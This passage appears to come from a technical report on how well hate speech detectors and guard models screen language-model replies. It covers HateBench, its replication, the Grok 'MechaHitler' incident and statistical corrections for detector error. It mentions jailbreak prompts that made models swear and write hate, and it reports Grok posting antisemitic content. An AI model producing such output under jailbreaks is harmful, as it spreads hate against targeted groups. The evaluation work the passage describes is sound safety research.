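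The audit ended in August 2024, a month before OpenAI replaced its model, so the OpenAI figures describe the old one. As with HateBench, the false-positive rates probably overstate how often the services would wrongly flag everyday text.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same sentences. They built 958,500 hateful sentences from templates, combining 125 groups with hostile phrases and, in most cases, a call for exclusion or violence. The table shows six systems' average scores for sentences about two of the groups. Mistral is a French AI company.

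| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's endpoint has by far the largest gap between the two groups. This fits its definition of hate, which covers religion but not political views. Mistral's endpoint hardly distinguishes between them. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

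These differences overstate how often the systems would reach different decisions, because the systems use different scales. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's endpoint flags text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags text scoring above 0.629, so if both gave a text 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it. They also gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, and a written policy might have brought those models' answers closer together.

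The disagreement is harder to dismiss when a sentence pairs praise with a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people". For such sentences with racial slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores from 0.855 to 0.998, and OpenAI's endpoint gave scores from 0.018 to 0.142. Either result is defensible. The high scores make sense because calling people by a slur is insulting even when the rest of the sentence is praise, but a model that gives such high scores because of the slur itself might also flag a question about the slur's history.

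A second detector would therefore catch some of what the first misses, but would also add its own false alarms. Guard models disagree in a similar way. Stranisci and colleagues found that these models flag mentions of some groups more often than others.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X, where it answers users in public. It praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and wrote "every damn time" about people with Jewish surnames, a phrase antisemites use to suggest that Jews are always to blame. xAI deleted posts and announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The company later blamed a change to the code around the model, which had been live for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by users.

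Output screening suits this setting well. Posts on X don't appear word by word, so xAI could have held each one for several seconds while a guard model checked it together with the conversation. This could have stopped many of the openly hateful posts.

The choice of detector would have mattered, however, because much of the hate took the form of praise. When Fasching and Lelkes tested positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, the average score was above 0.99 from Mistral's endpoint and 0.03 from OpenAI's. For positive sentences about Nazis, the highest and lowest systems' scores differed by 0.94. A developer using a low-scoring detector could have let praise of Hitler through. The remark about surnames would have been even harder to catch, because it contains no slur and makes sense only to someone who knows the phrase and can see the name.

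A screen would not have corrected the instructions that caused the posts, so Grok would have kept writing such posts for as long as the change was live. But the number of blocked posts would have risen suddenly. If xAI had logged that number and set an alert on it, its staff might have found the fault well before 16 hours had passed.

### A million replies a day

The harm from false alarms depends on how rare hateful replies are. In OpenAI's 2022 sample, 0.17% of the traffic was hateful, or 1,700 in a million. Recent models write much less hate speech. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol produces 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, or 86 in a million. The table's figures are for a hypothetical screen that catches 75% of hateful replies, roughly the recall of OpenAI's service on Civil Comments, and blocks everything it flags.

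| False-positive rate | Harmless replies blocked per day | Share of blocked replies that are hateful, if 1,700 are hateful | The same share, if 86 are hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 56% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 93% | 39% |

With a well-behaved model and a 1% false-positive rate, the service would block about 10,000 harmless replies a day to stop about 65 hateful ones, and about 21 hateful replies would still get through. If reviewers checked each blocked reply for 30 seconds, the work would take about 84 hours a day, or more than ten full-time shifts. Checking users' messages as well would interrupt conversations more often.

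The detector itself causes little delay. Perspective responds in about a tenth of a second, according to Hartmann and colleagues, which is barely noticeable to any one user, though it adds up to 28 hours across a million replies. Holding back the whole reply causes a much longer delay. If a model takes ten seconds to write a reply and could have shown the first words after half a second, each user waits 9.5 seconds longer to start reading, which adds up to 110 days across a million replies. This is why developers stream replies despite the risk, or check them a sentence at a time.

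Fees are modest by comparison. At the prices listed in the 2025 audit, checking a million 1,000-character replies a day would cost $400 with Microsoft, $1,000 with Amazon and $5,000 with Google, while OpenAI's endpoint was free.

A developer can cut the false alarms with the same two-step check that PleIAs uses on training data. A slower model such as gpt-oss-safeguard would reread the 10,000 or so replies that a fast classifier flags. If the slower model takes two seconds per reply, it would add less than six hours of waiting a day in total, compared with 23 days if it read every reply. If it cleared nine in ten of the false alarms, about 1,000 harmless replies would remain blocked. The classifier's threshold should be low, because the slower model can't catch harmful replies that the classifier doesn't flag.

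## Tests of detectors on text written by language models

Developers who use detectors to grade or screen a chatbot's replies need to know how well they work on model-written text. The most direct test is HateBench, which Shen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

### How HateBench works

The team took six short prompts from earlier research on toxicity in ChatGPT, each with a slot for an identity group. One asked the model to say something about the group, two asked for something good or positive, and three asked for something toxic, harmful or negative. The team filled the slot with 34 groups, covering race, religion, citizenship status, gender, sexual orientation and disability, and sent the prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four open models with about seven billion parameters each. Every model received each completed prompt three times on its own and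 three times inside each of two jailbreak prompts, which produced 11,016 replies in total.

Two researchers labelled each reply under the UN definition of hate speech, and a third settled disagreements. After they set aside the refusals, 7,838 texts remained. The table shows where these came from. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The last column is Perspective's macro-averaged F1 on each model's texts.

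| Model | Hateful | Harmless | Refusals | Agreement | Perspective's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 422 | 335 | 0.95 | 0.878 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 726 | 789 | 0.96 | 0.621 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 440 | 693 | 0.93 | 0.885 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 820 | 339 | 0.91 | 0.855 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 966 | 319 | 0.71 | 0.809 |
| OPT | 310 | 823 | 703 | 0.61 | 0.715 |
| All | 3,641 | 4,197 | 3,178 | 0.85 | 0.821 |

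OPT and Dolly2 often rambled, and the labellers agreed much less about their texts. Some of the detectors' apparent errors on these texts are therefore probably cases that people also disagree about.

Only 340 of the hateful texts in HateBench, about 9%, came from models without a jailbreak prompt. The rest came from jailbroken models, and both jailbreak prompts told the model to swear at least twice in every sentence. Most of the hate in HateBench is therefore likely to be blatant and crude, and much of the harmless text also contains swearing.

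### How the eight detectors did

Shen and colleagues found 62 English-language hate speech detectors on Hugging Face. They kept the four popular ones whose definitions of hate speech matched their own, then added Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and two versions of Detoxify. For Perspective, they used the identity attack score rather than the general toxicity score, so the mismatch between toxicity and hate speech matters less here than in many other studies. The F1 scores in the table are macro-averaged.

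| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1, all generated texts | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, GPT-4 | F1, human-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.807 | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.793 | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.715 | 0.895 | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
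| Detoxify (Original) | 0.724 | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

TweetHate, a classifier trained on 13 collections of labelled tweets, ranks first because it raises few false alarms. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless texts, compared with 22% for Perspective. But it missed 19% of the hateful texts, more than any other detector except Detoxify (Unbiased). A developer looking for failures before a release might reasonably prefer OpenAI's endpoint, which missed 10%.

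The original study did not include a guard model. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later ran Llama Guard 3 on the same texts and measured a precision of 0.911 and a recall of 0.806. These figures give a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.87, roughly the same as TweetHate's, although Llama Guard 3 has eight billion parameters and TweetHate is far smaller. Llama Guard 3 can also judge many kinds of harm that TweetHate does not cover.

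### Why the scores fall on GPT-4

Perspective's F1 drops from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and OpenAI's endpoint falls almost as far. Shen and colleagues conclude that current detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models because those models write better and have larger vocabularies. If that were the reason, one would expect detectors to miss more of GPT-4's hate speech than of GPT-3.5's.

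The paper does not give Perspective's recall on GPT-4, but it contains enough information to calculate it. (The calculation that follows is not in the paper.) GPT-4 wrote 321 hateful and 726 harmless texts, and Perspective judged 46.3% of the harmless ones correctly. That is 336 texts, so it wrongly flagged the other 390. The F1 for either class is

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + all errors)

where "correct" counts the texts in that class that the detector judged correctly, and "all errors" counts false alarms and misses together. The only unknown is the number of misses. Seven misses give

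F1 for hate speech = 2 × 314 / (2 × 314 + 390 + 7) = 0.613

F1 for harmless text = 2 × 336 / (2 × 336 + 390 + 7) = 0.629

and the mean of the two is 0.621, the published score. Six or eight misses would give 0.622 or 0.620.

| GPT-4's texts | Perspective flags | Perspective passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 314 | 7 | 321 |
| Harmless | 390 | 336 | 726 |

Perspective therefore caught 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts. By the same calculation, it caught 1,010 of GPT-3.5's 1,079, or 94%. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the false-positive rate rose much more than recall did, from 18% to 54%, and precision fell from 93% to 45%.

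A small part of the drop in Perspective's F1 comes from the mix of texts rather than the detector. Of GPT-3.5's texts, 72% were hateful, compared with 31% of GPT-4's. If Perspective had kept its GPT-3.5 error rates on GPT-4's texts, its F1 would have been 0.84. False alarms account for the rest of the drop.

Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores, and one of them, profanity, closely fits the number of harmless texts that Perspective wrongly flagged. They found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts (about 385) and 17% of GPT-3.5's (about 72). Perspective wrongly flagged 390 and 78, though the paper does not show that these were the same texts. OpenAI's endpoint also flagged as hate a harmless GPT-4 text that begins "Women are f*cking amazing at multitasking".

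The other explanation is that GPT-4's writing is more varied and harder to read. That could cause a detector to make mistakes, but it would be odd for those mistakes to be hundreds of false alarms and only seven misses.

GPT-4 probably swore so much because the jailbreak prompts told it to. Ordinary GPT-4 replies contain little profanity, so a false-positive rate of 54% is weak evidence of how Perspective would treat them. The rate is more relevant to models that swear in a friendly way, such as a game character or a chatbot that copies its user's style. If testers used Perspective to measure hate in such a model's output, most of the text they counted as hateful might be friendly swearing.

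The rest of the table offers little evidence that newer models are generally harder for detectors. Perspective did about as well on Vicuna and Baichuan2, both released in 2023, as on the older GPT-3.5. OPT, released in May 2022, is the oldest of the six models but has the second-lowest score. TweetHate's score barely changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Is generated hate easier to detect?

All eight detectors scored higher on the generated texts as a whole than on human-written ones, and seven did so even on GPT-4's texts alone. Gehman and colleagues' small check of Perspective on GPT-2's writing had suggested the opposite.

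The human-written texts came from Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They differ from the generated texts in more than who wrote them. Every HateBench prompt names a group and asks for an opinion of it, so the target is usually obvious, while a social media comment may make no sense outside the argument it came from. More than 11,000 crowdworkers labelled the comments, and three specialists labelled the generated texts, so the comments are probably labelled less consistently.

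Zhang and colleagues compared detectors on HateBench and three collections of human-written text. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and Davidson contains tweets. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Detector | Davidson | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech | HateBench (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.8 | 79.9 | 55.5 | 85.3 |
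| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 90.8 | 71.7 | 68.8 | 82.7 |
| LFTW | 82.3 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 79.4 |
| Detoxify | 73.6 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 75.4 |

Two of the four detectors scored higher on Davidson's tweets than on the generated text in HateBench. For all four, the gap between the highest and lowest scores on the three human-written collections was larger than the gap between the average of those scores and the HateBench score. The choice of human-written collection therefore matters at least as much as whether a person or a model wrote the text. Shen and colleagues chose Measuring Hate Speech, which was the hardest human-written collection for three of the four detectors.

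Blatant generated hate may still be easy to spot. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used modified Llama 3 and Qwen models to write toxic versions of neutral sentences. The models drew on a small, repetitive vocabulary of insults, so a detector that knows the common ones should catch most of this text. Models trained on the generated text to rewrite toxic sentences politely did up to 30% worse than models trained on toxic text written by people.

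Generated text can be more useful for training if it is deliberately varied. Zhang and colleagues had eight models write in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, used several models to label the results, and trained detectors on a balanced set of 67,000 texts. This training raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on the four collections in the table from 70.7 to 78.4. Three of those collections contain only human-written text, so what the detector learned from generated hate speech carried over to human writing.

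### Differences between groups

Perspective's F1 on generated text ranges from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. With about 230 texts per group, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but this gap is too large for that.

Shen and colleagues also compared the same groups in human-written text, and for sexual orientation the order reversed.

| Texts about | Perspective's F1, human-written | Perspective's F1, generated |
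|---|---|---|
| Bisexual people | 0.847 | 0.751 |
| Lesbians | 0.836 | 0.675 |
| Gay people | 0.804 | 0.667 |
| Straight people | 0.757 | 0.834 |

A developer who checked Perspective for bias on social media comments would have found a problem with how it treated straight people but not gay people. On a chatbot's replies, the developer would have found the reverse.

To find which words affect the scores most, the team replaced each word in 1,000 texts with a placeholder and recorded how much the score changed. The most influential word for Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and TweetHate was "gay". All three detectors' lists of influential words also included "lesbian", "whites" and "asians", along with insults such as "weak". The models had written plenty of praise for gay people in response to the positive prompts, and a detector that reacts to the word itself will flag some of that praise.

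In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 92.8 on texts about Christians but only 63.5 on texts about straight people and 73.8 on texts about men. These scores are for the hate class alone and tend to be higher when more of the texts are hateful. That helps explain the high score for Christians, where 61% of the texts were hateful, but not the lower score for men, where 62% were. Perspective did well on the same texts about straight people, so the gaps come at least partly from the detectors rather than from the way language models write about each group.

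### The 2026 replication

In September 2026, Becker and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam repeated the study. They ran the same eight detectors and OpenAI's newer moderation model on the original texts, then generated new texts with nine language models.

The two papers' F1 scores are not directly comparable, because the original used macro-averaged F1 and the replication used F1 for hate speech alone. The middle column of the table converts one to the other using the original paper's precision and recall figures.

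| Detector | Original, macro F1 | Original, converted to hate speech only | Replication, hate speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| OpenAI's older model | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| OpenAI's newer model | – | – | 0.838 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.819 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.785 | 0.802 |
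| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.722 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.724 | 0.811 |

After conversion, five of the eight original scores differ from the new ones by about 0.01 or less. The main exception is Detoxify (Unbiased), whose recall rose from 76% to 92%. Becker and colleagues describe this as an improvement in an updated detector, but a different threshold could equally explain it. The original paper does not state its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues contacted its authors and reconstructed the values from the stored scores. They then used their own thresholds, chosen to maximize each detector's F1 on these texts, so the replication's scores are close to a best case for each detector.

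The replication also provides a check on the recall calculation for GPT-4. That calculation implies that Perspective's hate-only F1 is 0.932 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.613 on GPT-4's. Becker and colleagues measured 0.933 and 0.613. They report that every detector improved on GPT-3.5, but for Perspective the two papers evidently got the same result and reported it differently.

With both versions of F1 available, one can make the same calculation for LFTW, whose overall precision and recall are identical in the two papers. It caught about 89% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and 91% of GPT-4's, while its false-positive rate rose from about 17% to 37%. A second detector therefore shows the same pattern as Perspective, with more false alarms on GPT-4 and no more misses. (One column of the replication is harder to trust. Perspective's score on Baichuan2's texts fell so far that no set of decisions could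 produce both papers' figures.)

The replication's new thresholds probably also explain why every detector except BERT-HateXplain did very badly on texts about gay people. Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts correctly and 508 harmless ones by mistake, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". These counts cannot be right as printed, since the original dataset has only 222 texts about gay people and the new one 314. The poor performance disappeared when the team went back to the original study's results, so they blame their thresholds. A threshold that gives the best overall score can still work badly for a particular group.

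The paper is also confusing about jailbroken models. It says that detectors consistently score lower on jailbroken output, but the details it gives suggest the opposite. For example, BERT-HateXplain scored below 0.5 on output from models that were not jailbroken, which the paper calls a notable drop. Hate-only F1 should be higher on jailbroken output because more of that output is hateful. In the original dataset, 61% of the jailbroken texts are hateful, compared with 14% of the others. A detector with a recall of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 0.22 on both groups would have a hate-only F1 of 0.86 on the jailbroken texts and 0.54 on the rest. Neither a higher nor a lower score on jailbroken output would therefore show that jailbreaking makes hate easier or harder to recognise.

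### New models that wrote no hate

Becker and colleagues used the original six models for the fresh set and added GPT-5-nano, gpt-oss-20b (an open OpenAI model) and Mistral 7B. They had too many texts to label by hand, so they used GPT-5 mini to label them.

The researchers first tested this grader on the original texts. It matched the human label in 86.4% of cases, and 748 of its 1,066 mismatches were harmless texts that it labeled hateful. With a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.817, it was only slightly better than the best of the detectors it was meant to grade. On a sample of 900 new texts that one of the researchers could compare with human labels, it matched the human label in 87.6% of cases overall but only 64% for OPT.

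A detector that makes the same mistakes as the grader is marked correct on them. OpenAI's newer moderation model scored 0.838 against human labels on the original texts and 0.891 against GPT-5 mini's labels on the new ones, well ahead of every other detector. Becker and colleagues suspect that it benefited from having the same developer as the grader. TweetHate, which has a different developer, fell from 0.844 to 0.824.

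| Model, new texts | Hateful | Harmless | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b produced no text that the grader called hateful, even with the jailbreak prompts that had worked on GPT-4 before. This is a good result for the models, though it covers only two old and widely known jailbreaks. But without hateful texts, nobody can measure a detector's recall on this output. The paper still concludes that detectors perform significantly worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5". For GPT-4, that conclusion rests on the old texts and, for at least two detectors, on false positives. For GPT-5-nano, there is no evidence about how often detectors miss hate speech, though its 315 harmless texts would be enough for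 a rough estimate of the false-positive rate.

Mistral 7B produced more hateful text than any other model in either study and refused almost no requests. Detectors are still needed despite the lack of hateful text from OpenAI's models, because anyone can get such text from an open model.

### Veiled hate from a model

HateBench's prompts are direct requests for hate. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for hate that would be harder to recognise, Perspective detected 64% of the hateful texts in one set of replies and OpenAI's endpoint detected 91%. The percentages suggest that the set had only 22 hateful texts, so the true figures could be quite different, but a gap between the two detectors is plausible. Both HateBench and its replication found that detectors often miss hateful text that someone has deliberately altered.

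ToxiGen, the collection of GPT-3 statements about minority groups, provides a larger test of veiled hate. Hartmann and colleagues used 7,800 ToxiGen statements in their audit of commercial services, along with texts from three other collections. The table compares the ToxiGen results with those for SBIC, the human-written collection of implied stereotypes. AUC, shown here as a percentage, measures how well the scores separate hateful from harmless texts across all thresholds. The table omits OpenAI because its published error rates for ToxiGen are inconsistent with its published accuracy.

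| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | SBIC: hateful missed | AUC, ToxiGen / SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 25.1% | 79.2 / 72.7 |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 65.0 / 66.2 |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 42.0% | 67.0 / 68.1 |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 55.0% | 82.9 / 73.9 |

All four services missed more of the veiled hate that a model wrote. Perspective missed three quarters of it, but caught 98% of GPT-4's swearing. The last column shows that the services could tell hateful from harmless text about as well in both collections, and that Perspective and Amazon did so better on the generated one. ToxiGen's statements mostly get low scores because they contain so few slurs or swear words. Perspective would have caught many more of the hateful ones with a lower threshold, and its false-positive rate of 1.2% was low enough to leave plenty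 of room for that.

A lower threshold would not help where a service is biased against a group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

ToxiGen may also make generated text seem harder to classify than it is, because its makers used a method called ALICE to adjust the toxicity of some statements. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests for language models, notes that several classifiers had trouble classifying ALICE's output.

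SoftHateBench, for which DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the veiled hate, has a similar problem because the way its posts were selected widens the gap in detection rates between open and veiled hate. For the open hate used as a comparison, Su and colleagues kept only posts that more than seven of eleven detectors flagged. At least five of those detectors were also among the twelve systems in the final test, so the average detection rate of 76.8% on open hate was bound to be high. They also discarded veiled arguments that two further classifiers recognised as hateful.

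The paper's appendix has a fairer comparison, which includes harmless arguments that DeepSeek wrote by the same procedure but with a friendly conclusion.

| Accuracy | HateCheck | Latent Hatred (veiled, human-written) | SoftHateBench (veiled, generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 95.1% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.6% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| gpt-oss | 92.8% | 76.6% | 55.1% |

All three models did worse on the generated arguments than on tweets in which people had veiled their hate. DeepSeek-V3.1 did badly on text it had written itself, so using the same model as author and judge does not guarantee a good result. The task can be done, since a majority of three annotators gave the intended answer for 85.7% of a balanced sample. GPT-5 mini, which labelled the replication's new texts, scored well below that, so it may have labelled any politely argued hate among them as harmless.

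### What nobody has tested

The largest gap in these tests is refusals, which both HateBench and its replication removed before running the detectors. Refusals made up 83% of GPT-5-nano's replies. A refusal can mention the targeted group and describe what the user wanted, and OpenAI warns that its endpoint may flag such text. If a detector flags even a few per cent of refusals, it could make a model that produced no hate speech appear to produce a fair amount.

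The detectors in these studies also received each text without its prompt, so the results do not cover replies that are hateful only when read with the prompt. Testing a guard model such as Llama Guard 3 this way may underestimate its performance. *The Scales of Justitia* reports the same criticism of toxicity research in general, which relies mostly on social media posts rather than conversations with AI systems.

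HateBench and its replication used only English text. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) measured how often models gave hateful replies in Singapore's less-resourced languages, using GPT-4o mini to label the replies. GPT-4o mini was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own replies. The study checked its labels against human ones but was not designed to compare detectors, so a developer choosing a detector for Malay or Tamil replies has only tests on human-written text to rely on.

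Finally, these tests provide little evidence about the models people use now. GPT-5-nano dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Any hate speech that newer models write is likely to be rarer and less crude than what a jailbroken GPT-3.5 produced in HateBench. The closest available evidence is the veiled text from GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and detectors missed far more of it.

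## Checking a detector on one's own model

None of the published tests covers the model that a developer is about to release. The developer can fill the gap by having people read some of the model's own output and comparing their labels with the detector's decisions. The check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the model's replies to real users or, before release, to realistic prompts. Keep the refusals, and keep each reply together with its prompt.
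2. Run the detector on the sample at the threshold it will have in use.
3. Have people label the flagged texts and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If the detector flags too many to read, a random sample of the flagged texts is enough.
4. Estimate the detector's recall and false-positive rate from the labels, and use them to correct the measured rate of hate.
5. Repeat the check whenever the model, the detector or the threshold changes.

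Annotators should get the flagged and unflagged texts shuffled together, because people who know that a detector flagged a text may look harder for something wrong with it.

### From labels to error rates

Suppose a detector flags 5,000 of 100,000 replies, and people label 1,000 of the flagged replies and 2,000 of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
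| Labelled by people | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Hateful, among those labelled | 614 | 10 | 624 |
| Hateful, scaled up to all replies | 3,070 | 475 | 3,545 |

The annotators read one in five of the flagged replies but fewer than one in forty of the rest, so the developer has to scale each group's counts up to the group's full size before combining them. Recall is then 3,070 / 3,545, or 87%, and the false-positive rate is 1,930 / 96,455, or 2%. Using the raw labels (614 / 624) would overstate recall as 98%.

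The recall estimate depends heavily on the ten hateful replies that the detector missed. Another sample of 2,000 could easily have contained five or eighteen such replies, so the true recall could be from about 78% to 93%.

The labels also show directly that about 3.5% of the replies were hateful. The developer needs a formula only for later batches from the same model that the detector has scored but nobody has labelled.

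### Correcting the flagged rate

The texts a detector flags are a mixture of hateful ones it has caught and harmless ones it has mistaken for hate:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

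This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for results from graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

The table applies it to two models. The detector flags 5% of the replies from each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 5% | 5% |
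| Recall | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| True rate | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Share of flagged replies that are hateful | 61% | 21% |

Model A writes about three times as much hate as model B, although the detector flags the same share of each model's output. A developer who measured the false-positive rate on model A and reused it for model B would also conclude that the two models write equal amounts of hate. Differences this large in error rates occur in practice. On HateBench, Perspective's false-positive rate was three times as high for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5.

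Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can even give a worse result than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small open models on biology questions, with Mistral Large grading the answers as right or wrong. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

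This happened because the grader judged Gemma's answers much less reliably than Qwen's. The divisor in the formula, recall minus the false-positive rate, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to publish this divisor for each model and to make weaker claims if it is low or differs between models.

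### When hate is rarer than false alarms

Suppose a model writes hate speech in 0.1% of its replies, and the detector has a recall of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 1.09% of the replies, and 92% of those flags are mistakes. To estimate the true rate, the developer has to subtract the false-positive rate from the share of replies flagged, and the two are almost equal. If the false-positive rate was measured on 1,000 harmless texts, its margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected rate could come out at 0.8% or well below zero.

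The correction can produce a negative rate of hate, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a classifier that compares items from different peer reviewers, replaces negative results with zero. For a hate speech detector, a zero obtained this way means only that the developer cannot distinguish the hate from the false alarms. The replacement also raises the average estimate, because it removes results that are too low and keeps those that are too high.

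*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples content and labels it with a language model to estimate the daily share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes the measured rate 90% too high, even with a recall of 0.9. Poor recall distorts the rate less, since missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but corrects it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

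Labeling more texts improves the estimate of the false-positive rate only slowly. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 harmless texts. Raising the threshold until people can read every flagged text and discard the false alarms is usually better. The remaining uncertainty is how much hate speech the detector missed.

### Why recall is expensive to measure

Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of a million replies, and people confirm that 1,500 of those are hateful. They also read 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged replies and find none that are hateful.

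If a share q of the unflagged replies is hateful, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is

(1 − q)^3,000

This falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%. Any larger share would probably have shown up in the sample, so 0.1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. But 0.1% of 998,000 is about 1,000 replies. The detector may have missed none or as many as 1,000, so its recall is at least

1,500 / (1,500 + 1,000) = 60%

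and the developer cannot rule out any value between 60% and 100%. The true rate of hate is easier to pin down, at between 0.15% and 0.25%.

To show that recall is at least 90%, annotators would have to read about 18,000 unflagged replies and find no hateful ones. At 30 seconds each, that would take 150 hours. A detector with a recall of exactly 90% would still usually fail this test, because a sample that large would contain about three hateful replies it had missed.

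Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels are needed for a more ordinary estimate, one that falls within 20% of the true value 95% of the time. The answer is about 9,500 if 1% of the texts are hateful and 96,000 if 0.1% are. They nevertheless argue that platforms should report recall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires "accuracy" to be reported but doesn't define it. In their test, a filter with ten keywords classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones.

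### Sampling by score

Missed hate is usually more common just below the threshold than among the lowest scores. A developer can therefore group the unflagged texts by score, label more texts from the groups likely to contain hate, and weight each group's result by its size. The estimate of missed hate remains unbiased even if the scores are poor, because people decide what is hateful. On comments from six Reddit communities, Wei and colleagues needed 15–42% fewer labels this way.

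Suppose the detector in the last example missed 220 hateful replies, 200 of them among the 20,000 unflagged replies with the highest scores. A random sample of 3,000 from all unflagged replies would contain none of the 220 about half the time. If the annotators instead read a random 1,500 of those 20,000, they would find about 15 hateful replies, enough for a rough estimate of the 200.

However, the guarantee gets weaker because the annotators can now read only 1,500 of the other 978,000 replies. Even if they find no hate in those 1,500, the 978,000 could still include up to about 1,950 hateful replies. Sampling by score improves the best estimate if low-scoring texts are almost free of hate, but it does little to prove that they are. Coded hate is the most likely exception, because detectors often score it low. Using the scores of a second, different detector to choose texts gives some protection.

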